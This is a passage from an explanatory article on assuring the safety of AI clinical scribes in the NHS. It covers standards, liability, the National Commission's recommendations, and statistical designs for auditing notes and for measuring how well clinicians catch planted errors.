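Local changes could cause problems with scribes too. Several suppliers of prescribing software told HSSIB that they were responsible for its safety only until a trust configured it. Some scribes let a trust write its own note templates. In the Tortus experiments, changing the instructions altered the number of errors severalfold, so a supplier's test results may not apply once a trust has rewritten the template. In civil aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer must approve any change to safety-critical software.

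HSSIB found that some trusts lacked the resources and expertise to judge suppliers' compliance, and that safety officers could have too little time. Trust staff said that suppliers did not always provide a new safety case with an upgrade and might send only a note of the changes. This matters even more for a scribe, because its error rate can change when the supplier replaces the underlying model. Suppliers described some trusts' questions as "relatively formulaic" and feared that a checklist could give false reassurance.

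Outside bodies are unlikely to notice a poor assessment. NHS England received no feedback on whether trusts followed the standards and took no action against those that did not. Some of its staff thought enforcement was the CQC's job. The CQC told HSSIB that it might be able to confirm that a safety case existed but would be unlikely to assess it, because that takes technical skills.

In 2022 HSSIB's predecessor asked the CQC to consider including compliance with DCB0160 in its regulatory model. In 2026 HSSIB repeated the request in stronger terms and recommended a system of expert external assurance. Both recommendations concern prescribing software, so implementing them might not cover scribes, which are the subject of a separate HSSIB investigation.

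### The National Commission and the rules now in force

On 10 September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations. Its main conclusion was that regulation should cover a product's whole life and every organisation involved, in proportion to the risk. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes several that bear on the clinician's check:

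- Contracts should set out the risk controls that the supplier and the health provider each commit to, so that frontline staff are not left "carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".
- Health departments should produce a toolkit that helps providers judge whether they are ready to use an AI product safely.
- Manufacturers should report more regularly on how AI devices perform, and the Yellow Card scheme should improve.
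- Regulators should deal with the known limitations of self-declared Class I status.
- Manufacturers that break the law should face stronger penalties, including fines.

The Commission also wants patients to know when AI is part of their care, according to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*.

Some of these proposals may do little about scribes. Performance reports and penalties apply to medical devices, and the MHRA had placed plain scribes outside that category six weeks earlier. The Commission also called for a clearer definition of a medical device, which could bring plain scribes back into the category or confirm their exclusion. Better contracts could help whether or not scribes count as devices.

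The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records that on 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out first steps for each. Acceptance does not itself change any rule, and the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) describes a coordinated UK-wide approach to implementation that is still to come. One early step is a new phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing regulatory methods with real products. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that this phase will focus on monitoring AI devices after launch.

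| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | In force; NHS bodies must "have regard to" them |
| DTAC | New form in use since April |
| Scribe supplier registry | Open; suppliers certify themselves |
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | In force for scribes with a medical purpose |
| MHRA guidance on scribes | Current; interprets the law but creates no legal duties |
| The Commission's recommendations | Accepted, but not law |

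An organisation with a duty to "have regard to" a standard must consider it but may depart from it for good reason. The NHS Standard Contract, however, requires compliance with the two safety standards. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that the law has allowed standards to be made binding on NHS bodies since July 2025, and on IT suppliers since February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers in future versions of the standards.

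The current standards date from 2018 and need replacing soon. NHS England accepts that they do not adequately address AI or ambient voice technology, and HSSIB reports that they will cease to be valid after July 2027. In 11 focus groups, suppliers, NHS organisations and safety officers agreed that the standards should stay mandatory but considered existing compliance checks insufficient. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. HTN reports that one question was whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. HSSIB could not establish how anyone would monitor compliance under the new law.

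### Who answers for the wrong dose

If the wrong dose harms the woman with swollen ankles, the GP who approved the note is the most obvious person to blame. A 2025 summary of the NHS England guidance, prepared for local medical committees, describes the final output as "legally and clinically attributable to the practitioner".

It is less clear who would pay compensation. NHS England describes liability for AI as "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law. A trust or practice may have a non-delegable duty of care, which means it remains responsible to the patient even if another party did part of the work. If the supplier has not accepted liability or has too little cover, the claim may fall on the trust or practice, which could then take the supplier to court. NHS England therefore advises buyers to settle responsibilities in the contract, including for any templates they write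 themselves. Surrey and Sussex LMCs warn that the organisation or the individual clinician is liable for using a tool that breaks the rules.

All three parties could have contributed to the wrong dose. The table suggests what a claim might examine.

| Party | Possible failing | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GP | Approved the note without a reasonable check | How long the draft was open, and what was on the screen |
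| Practice | Relied on a check without reason to think it worked | Its hazard log, training and audits |
| Supplier | Released a product that often got doses wrong | Its test results, updates and error reports |

Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. It agreed that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. Medical Protection has an interest in protecting its members, but the technology trade body techUK had also called for clearer guidance on liability because the current confusion makes people afraid.

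English courts generally judge a doctor by what a reasonably competent colleague would have done, so research on how often doctors catch errors could affect a claim. If it showed that competent GPs miss two out of three wrong doses, a GP who had read the draft and missed a wrong dose would have a stronger defence, but the practice's defence would be weaker because it had listed that check in its hazard log as the main control. A GP who had approved the draft without reading it would have little defence whatever the research showed.

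## What safety assurance would need to measure

Hazard logs omit the detection rate, and regulators have heard about this gap. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that participants in a February 2025 workshop on hallucinations said current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect them.

Five measurements would supply the missing evidence. No published proposal appears to contain all five, so the table separates ideas already in regulators' reports from those that follow from research findings.

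| Quantity | How to obtain it | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before review, by severity | Compare drafts with the audio | Published: Airlock participants proposed combining frequency with severity |
| Detection rate | Plant known errors and count how many clinicians correct | Follows from the experiment by Biro and colleagues |
| Checking and correcting time | Software logs, plus observation of a sample | Logs published by the Airlock; observation follows from the evidence |
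| Residual errors | Compare signed notes with the audio, without telling reviewers how each note was written | NHS England asks for accuracy audits; the audio and blinding follow from the evidence |
| Spread | Look for copies of residual errors in later letters, codes and summaries | Airlock participants proposed measuring downstream impact; the tracing follows from the evidence |

A trust would need to break down each result by patient group and repeat the measurements after each model update. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) recommends monitoring subgroups where differences matter clinically, and describes change plans that specify the evidence required before and after an update.

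### Errors before and after the check

A trust can measure errors before and after clinicians review notes from the same consultations if it keeps the audio, the draft and the signed note, with patients' consent. Software picks the notes at random after clinicians sign them, so nobody can take extra care over the ones that auditors will read. A reviewer listens to the audio and lists the errors in both versions, without knowing which is which. The clinician corrected any error that appears only in the draft and introduced any that appears only in the signed note.

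The trust has to define a serious error before the review starts. It could use the Tortus study's definition of a major error, which is one that could change diagnosis or management. A second reviewer should repeat part of the review to show how often the two reviewers agree.

To measure error rates by patient group, a trust needs to sample each group deliberately. Suppose 20% of a trust's patients take ten or more medicines. The trust audits 300 drafts for these patients and finds 24 with a serious error (8%), then audits 300 for other patients and finds 6 (2%). Pooling the samples gives 5%, which is too high for the trust as a whole because patients on ten or more medicines make up half the sample but only 20% of its patients. Weighting each group by its real size gives 3.2%.

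An audit that finds no serious errors is less reassuring than it sounds. If there are none in the sample, the true rate could still be as high as:

Upper limit (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ number of notes

If a check of 300 notes finds no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 in every 10,000 notes. In the MHRA report on hallucinations, SmartGuideline, an AutoMedica tool that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines, produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, while GPT-4o produced 6 in 80. If the tests were independent, SmartGuideline's true rate could still be as high as 0.9%. The tool also responded 35 times that it lacked information it had, so a test that counted only hallucinations would have missed its main weakness.

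### Planting errors

A comparison of drafts with signed notes gives a detection rate for real errors, but only a rough one. If 5% of 600 drafts contain a serious error, there are 30 errors to study. Should clinicians catch 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. The number of errors needed for a given margin is:

Errors needed = 1.96² × detection rate × (1 − detection rate) ÷ margin²

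A trust needs about 369 errors to estimate a 60% detection rate to within 5 percentage points. To find that many in ordinary drafts, it would have to check about 7,400 drafts against the audio. A seeded-error test avoids this audit because researchers put known errors into the AI output.

If each clinician sees several errors, the design effect increases the required total, as in the Kenyan trial. The next table uses an invented correlation of 0.1 between results from the same clinician.

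| Planted errors per clinician | Errors needed | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369 | 369 |
| 5 | 517 | 104 |
| 10 | 701 | 71 |

These totals cover all errors together. A trust that wanted equally precise results for omissions and false statements would need this many of each.

A scribe test should have clinicians check notes of consultations they led themselves, and actors can play the patients. The clinician takes a history and agrees a plan, and the scribe drafts the note. Before the clinician sees the draft, the testers introduce errors they planned for that actor's script, such as changing a dose, adding "no breathlessness" or deleting an allergy. The clinician then checks and approves the draft as usual. Tests of record summaries can use invented patient records.

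The planted errors should resemble the ones the draft audit found, in similar proportions. Some drafts should have no planted error, so that the test also measures how often clinicians replace correct text with something wrong.

All this has to happen in a simulation copy, a separate version of the record software that contains no real patient records and cannot send letters or prescriptions. Planting errors in live records would be more realistic, but a clinician who missed a planted dosing error would sign off the wrong dose. Even if the software revealed the error immediately afterwards, a crash before it did so could leave the error in a patient's record.

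A simulation will probably overestimate the detection rate because, as in the vignette experiments, clinicians know they are in a study and errors are unusually common. Testers have to plant errors in more than 5% of drafts, since at 5% they would need over 10,000 drafts to reach 517 errors. They can use the audit of signed notes to correct the estimate. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians catch 60% of errors in the simulation. The error rate in signed notes should then be 2%. If the audit finds 3.2%, clinicians are catching only 36% at work. Either they check less carefully at work, or the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

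### Checking time and spread

Logs can record when a clinician opens a draft, scrolls to the end, opens the transcript, starts editing and approves the note. An observer still has to watch a sample of checks, because a clinician may open a draft without reading it. If checking times have a standard deviation of about a minute, observing 139 checks would be enough to estimate the average to within 10 seconds. More would be needed if the observer watched the same few clinicians repeatedly.

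Participants at another Airlock workshop, held in February 2026, suggested that falling review times could reveal weakening oversight, but cautioned that many other things affect how clinicians behave (MHRA, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*). Measuring the share of planted errors that clinicians catch helps to interpret the change. If average checking time falls from 60 seconds to 30 and clinicians still catch 60% of planted errors, they have become more efficient. If they now catch only 35%, the trust has saved time but weakened its main safeguard.

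To measure how far errors spread, auditors search the patient's later letters, codes and AI summaries for copies of errors found in signed notes. They must correct an error as soon as they find it, so they cannot leave it in place to track its spread. They could instead audit notes four weeks after signing, when the referral letter and the codes usually exist, then correct every copy. This would capture only early spread. An audit of a few hundred notes may also find fewer than ten serious errors, so trusts would have to combine their results to get a useful average.

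### One trust's plan

In this invented example, a hospital trust gives an AI scribe to 200 clinicians, who sign 10,000 notes a month drafted with it. The trust will tolerate a serious error in 1% of signed notes and regards 5% as clearly unacceptable.

Before launch, 60 clinicians each hold 12 five-minute consultations with actors and spend about two minutes checking the scribe's draft after each one. Three of each clinician's 12 drafts contain a planted error. The test takes 84 hours of clinicians' time and includes 180 planted errors, enough to estimate a 60% detection rate to within about 8 percentage points if the correlation between results from the same clinician is 0.1. The trust records the consultations so that it can run them through later versions of the scribe.

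After launch, auditors compare 100 randomly chosen signed notes with the audio each month. Every three months they audit another 100 notes for patients on ten or more medicines, and apply the same limits to that group separately.

| Result | Investigate | Pause use |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 100 signed notes | 2 or 3 | 4 or more |
| Predicted residual rate (draft error rate × share missed) | Above 1% | Above 3% |
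| Patient harm linked to an AI-drafted note | Any harm | Serious harm, until the trust understands the cause |

The limit of four errors is a compromise between unnecessary pauses and delayed ones. If the true error rate is 1%, the audit will trigger a pause in about 2% of months, which gives a 20% chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year. If the true rate is 5%, the audit has a 74% chance of triggering a pause in the first month and a 93% chance within two. In two months at that rate, clinicians would sign about 1,000 notes with a serious error. A larger monthly audit would trigger the pause sooner but cost more.

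The trust can use the predicted rate to decide whether to accept an update before it reaches patients. Suppose the supplier replaces the underlying model and 8% of drafts of the recorded consultations contain a serious error. If clinicians still catch 60% of these errors, 3.2% of signed notes would contain one, so the trust keeps the old version. If the draft error rate stays low, the trust accepts the update and repeats the simulation with clinicians, because the new model may make errors that are harder to notice.

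Small updates need testing too. In one of NHS England's Airlock tests, telling a summarising tool to write as a senior consultant made its summaries measurably more complete (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, 2026). Participants in the February 2026 workshop warned that minor changes can add up to a different product. The trust therefore reruns the recordings after every change and repeats all five measurements at least once a year.

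Pausing the scribe works only if the clinic can manage without it. The same participants pointed out that returning to a non-AI system may be unrealistic once staffing and working habits have changed. If the trust has used the time saved to book two more patients per clinic, its clinicians may have no time to type their own notes. The trust could keep a previous version of the scribe available, agree in advance which appointments it would cancel, or pause the scribe only for the patient group in which it fails.

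### How existing plans compare

NHS England's *Draft LLM Evaluation and Monitoring Framework v0.2.2*, a prototype and not NHS policy, divides monitoring into three groups. "Suitability in Context" covers whether the model still does the job it was designed for, "Wider Impact" covers responsible use, and "Quantifiable Changes" covers anything that metrics can track. The framework emphasises how often to review each item, what decisions it informs and what action should follow. This structure suits the trust's plan well, because a detection rate could go in the third group, with a pause as the action if the rate falls too far.

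NHS England's Airlock project shows how difficult measurement can be. Its Safe Summarisation tool drafts summaries of hospital stays, and the team tested it on invented patient notes. When the team replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, another LLM, which the team had not calibrated, rated the summaries as more complete and concise but less readable. When the team summarised and scored the same notes 500 times, the completeness scores varied widely. In another test, the team introduced a made-up disease halfway through the monitoring period, and the scores did not change until the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes. One explanation was that the model writing the summaries and the model scoring them lacked the same knowledge.

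The project team had also planned to test for over-reliance, which was the part of the project closest to measuring the clinician's check, but they dropped the test because they lacked time and an established group of users. A related project tracked how much users edited the summaries, but NHS England acknowledges that it would take further studies to link a fall in editing to over-reliance.

Phase 3 of the Airlock focuses on monitoring after launch and could include a planted-error test. It is open for applications, and the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page invites academics as well as manufacturers to propose solutions. One team could run the same test on several scribes in several trusts to reach sample sizes that a single trust cannot. The MHRA programme report already recommends guidance on how to demonstrate that human oversight is meaningful and how to tell when it weakens. But Airlock reports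 are not formal guidance, so a successful test would not by itself oblige anyone to repeat it.

In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, a vice-president of Accurx said the company reviews a random sample of its scribe's notes every month for accuracy and safety. Because the sample is random, it can be used to estimate an error rate. The statement does not include the sample size, the results or whether reviewers compare the notes with audio.

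Tortus's software instead scores each note against the transcript and can send low-scoring ones to a clinical administrator for review. It deletes the data after the review, or after 14 days at most. This is a good way to find faults quickly while protecting privacy, but the flagged notes are not a random sample, and reviewers who have only the transcript cannot reliably find speech recognition errors. The 14-day limit would rule out the four-week audit of spread unless patients agreed to longer storage.

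The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from CHAI, a US health AI coalition, suggests "near-zero" hallucination rates as a benchmark for decision support. A trust would have to turn "near-zero" into a number before it could use the benchmark to decide when to pause a tool. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would need to check about 3,000 outputs and find no hallucinations.

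### Costs, gaming and a fair comparison

The monthly audit is feasible for a large trust. If each note takes 20 minutes to compare with the audio, and a second reviewer repeats 20 of the 100, the work takes 40 hours, or about 14 seconds per note across 10,000 notes.

A practice with four GPs might produce 2,000 notes a month, and the same audit would take 72 seconds for every note produced, which could use up much of the time the scribe saves. Small practices should therefore share the work. If 50 practices use the same product, each could contribute two notes a month and about 48 minutes of reviewing. NHS England already tells organisations to ask their integrated care board for help if they lack the tools or skills to meet its standards, and a board could run the audit for all 50.

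Practices that share audits need to agree on what counts as a serious error. Health Innovation Network's *NHS TEST*, which describes an evaluation framework made at the request of NHS England's London region, argues that the NHS lacks a standard way to judge whether a technology is safe and effective. Even with pooling, each practice would still need to monitor how long its doctors spend checking drafts, because two notes a month are too few to show that they have stopped reading them.

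People may also try to improve the figures without improving safety. A supplier could tune its product to the test recordings, a trust could plant obvious errors, and clinicians could leave drafts open to make their checks look longer. An independent group should choose the errors, keep the recordings secret and replace some of them each year. Managers should not rank clinicians by detection rate. If each clinician were tested on three planted errors, one who normally catches 60% would miss all three about 6% of the time by chance. Staff who feared punishment would also check more carefully in the simulation than in their normal work.

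The most serious objection is that the NHS sets no such standard for notes that clinicians write themselves. On the Airlock's expert committee, some members wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription. Pausing an AI scribe that makes fewer serious errors than clinicians make when typing their own notes would make patients less safe.

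Auditors should therefore apply the same definition to clinician-written notes, without knowing which notes came from the scribe. If 2% of clinician-written notes contain a serious error, auditors would need about 2,400 notes of each kind for an 80% chance of showing that the scribe's rate is no more than one percentage point higher. Clustering by clinician would raise that number. A region could run this comparison once for each widely used product and use the results to set limits for its trusts.

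Even if notes drafted by an AI scribe and notes written by doctors had the same average error rate, there would still be a reason to monitor the scribe more often. A faulty update can put the same mistake into thousands of notes in every hospital that uses the product, whereas a doctor who starts making a new mistake affects only their own patients.

### When clinicians could check less

An automated checker does not get tired or bored when errors are rare. Tortus tested one on real consultations for the Airlock. The checker flags text that neither the transcript nor the clinician's added information supports, then removes or rewrites it. In 1,745 consultations, it reduced the average share of unsupported text fragments from 3.0% to 1.1%. In a smaller set of 580, the share of notes with an unsupported statement that could affect care fell from 39% to 20%.

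This is promising, but GPT-5.2, which acted as the judge, still found that one note in five contained an unsupported statement that could affect care. Tortus wrote the case study and used its own measure of unsupported text. The test did not cover omissions, and a checker that relies on the transcript will accept a misheard word.

As models and checkers improve, full review by a clinician will become harder to justify, as in the earlier example of 10,000 notes. Clinicians might do more good by spending that time with patients. A trust could then reduce the check in stages. Clinicians might first read only doses, allergies, new diagnoses and sentences the software has flagged, and later review only a random sample of notes.

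Regulators have begun to discuss easing controls on AI tools in stages. DeepX Health, which makes a tool for assessing possible skin cancers, used the Airlock to explore whether clinicians' confirmation of the tool's results could be reduced in stages under a pre-agreed plan. The National Commission has also recommended staged authorisation for new AI tools, which Healthcare Management compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Some participants in the hallucination workshop put clinical documentation and summarising in a "caution zone", where people should continue to supervise the model closely.

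The evidence for a reduced check should come from a randomised trial. Half the clinicians would read every draft in full, the other half would use the reduced check, and auditors who did not know which group each note came from would compare the signed notes with the audio. If 1% of fully checked notes contained a serious error, ruling out an increase of more than half a percentage point would take about 4,900 notes in each group, before allowing for clustering. At 20 minutes a note, the audit would take about 3,300 hours. That is too much for one trust but reasonable for a national programme that might save clinicians a minute on each of several million notes.

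The trial would also have to test the automated checker on the errors that clinicians miss. If the checker misses the same omissions, it will not make up for less human reading, even if its average score is good. Patients on many medicines need a separate result, with a sample size set for that group. Otherwise, thousands of accurate notes about simple problems could be used to justify lighter checks for the patients whose notes are most likely to contain a dangerous error.
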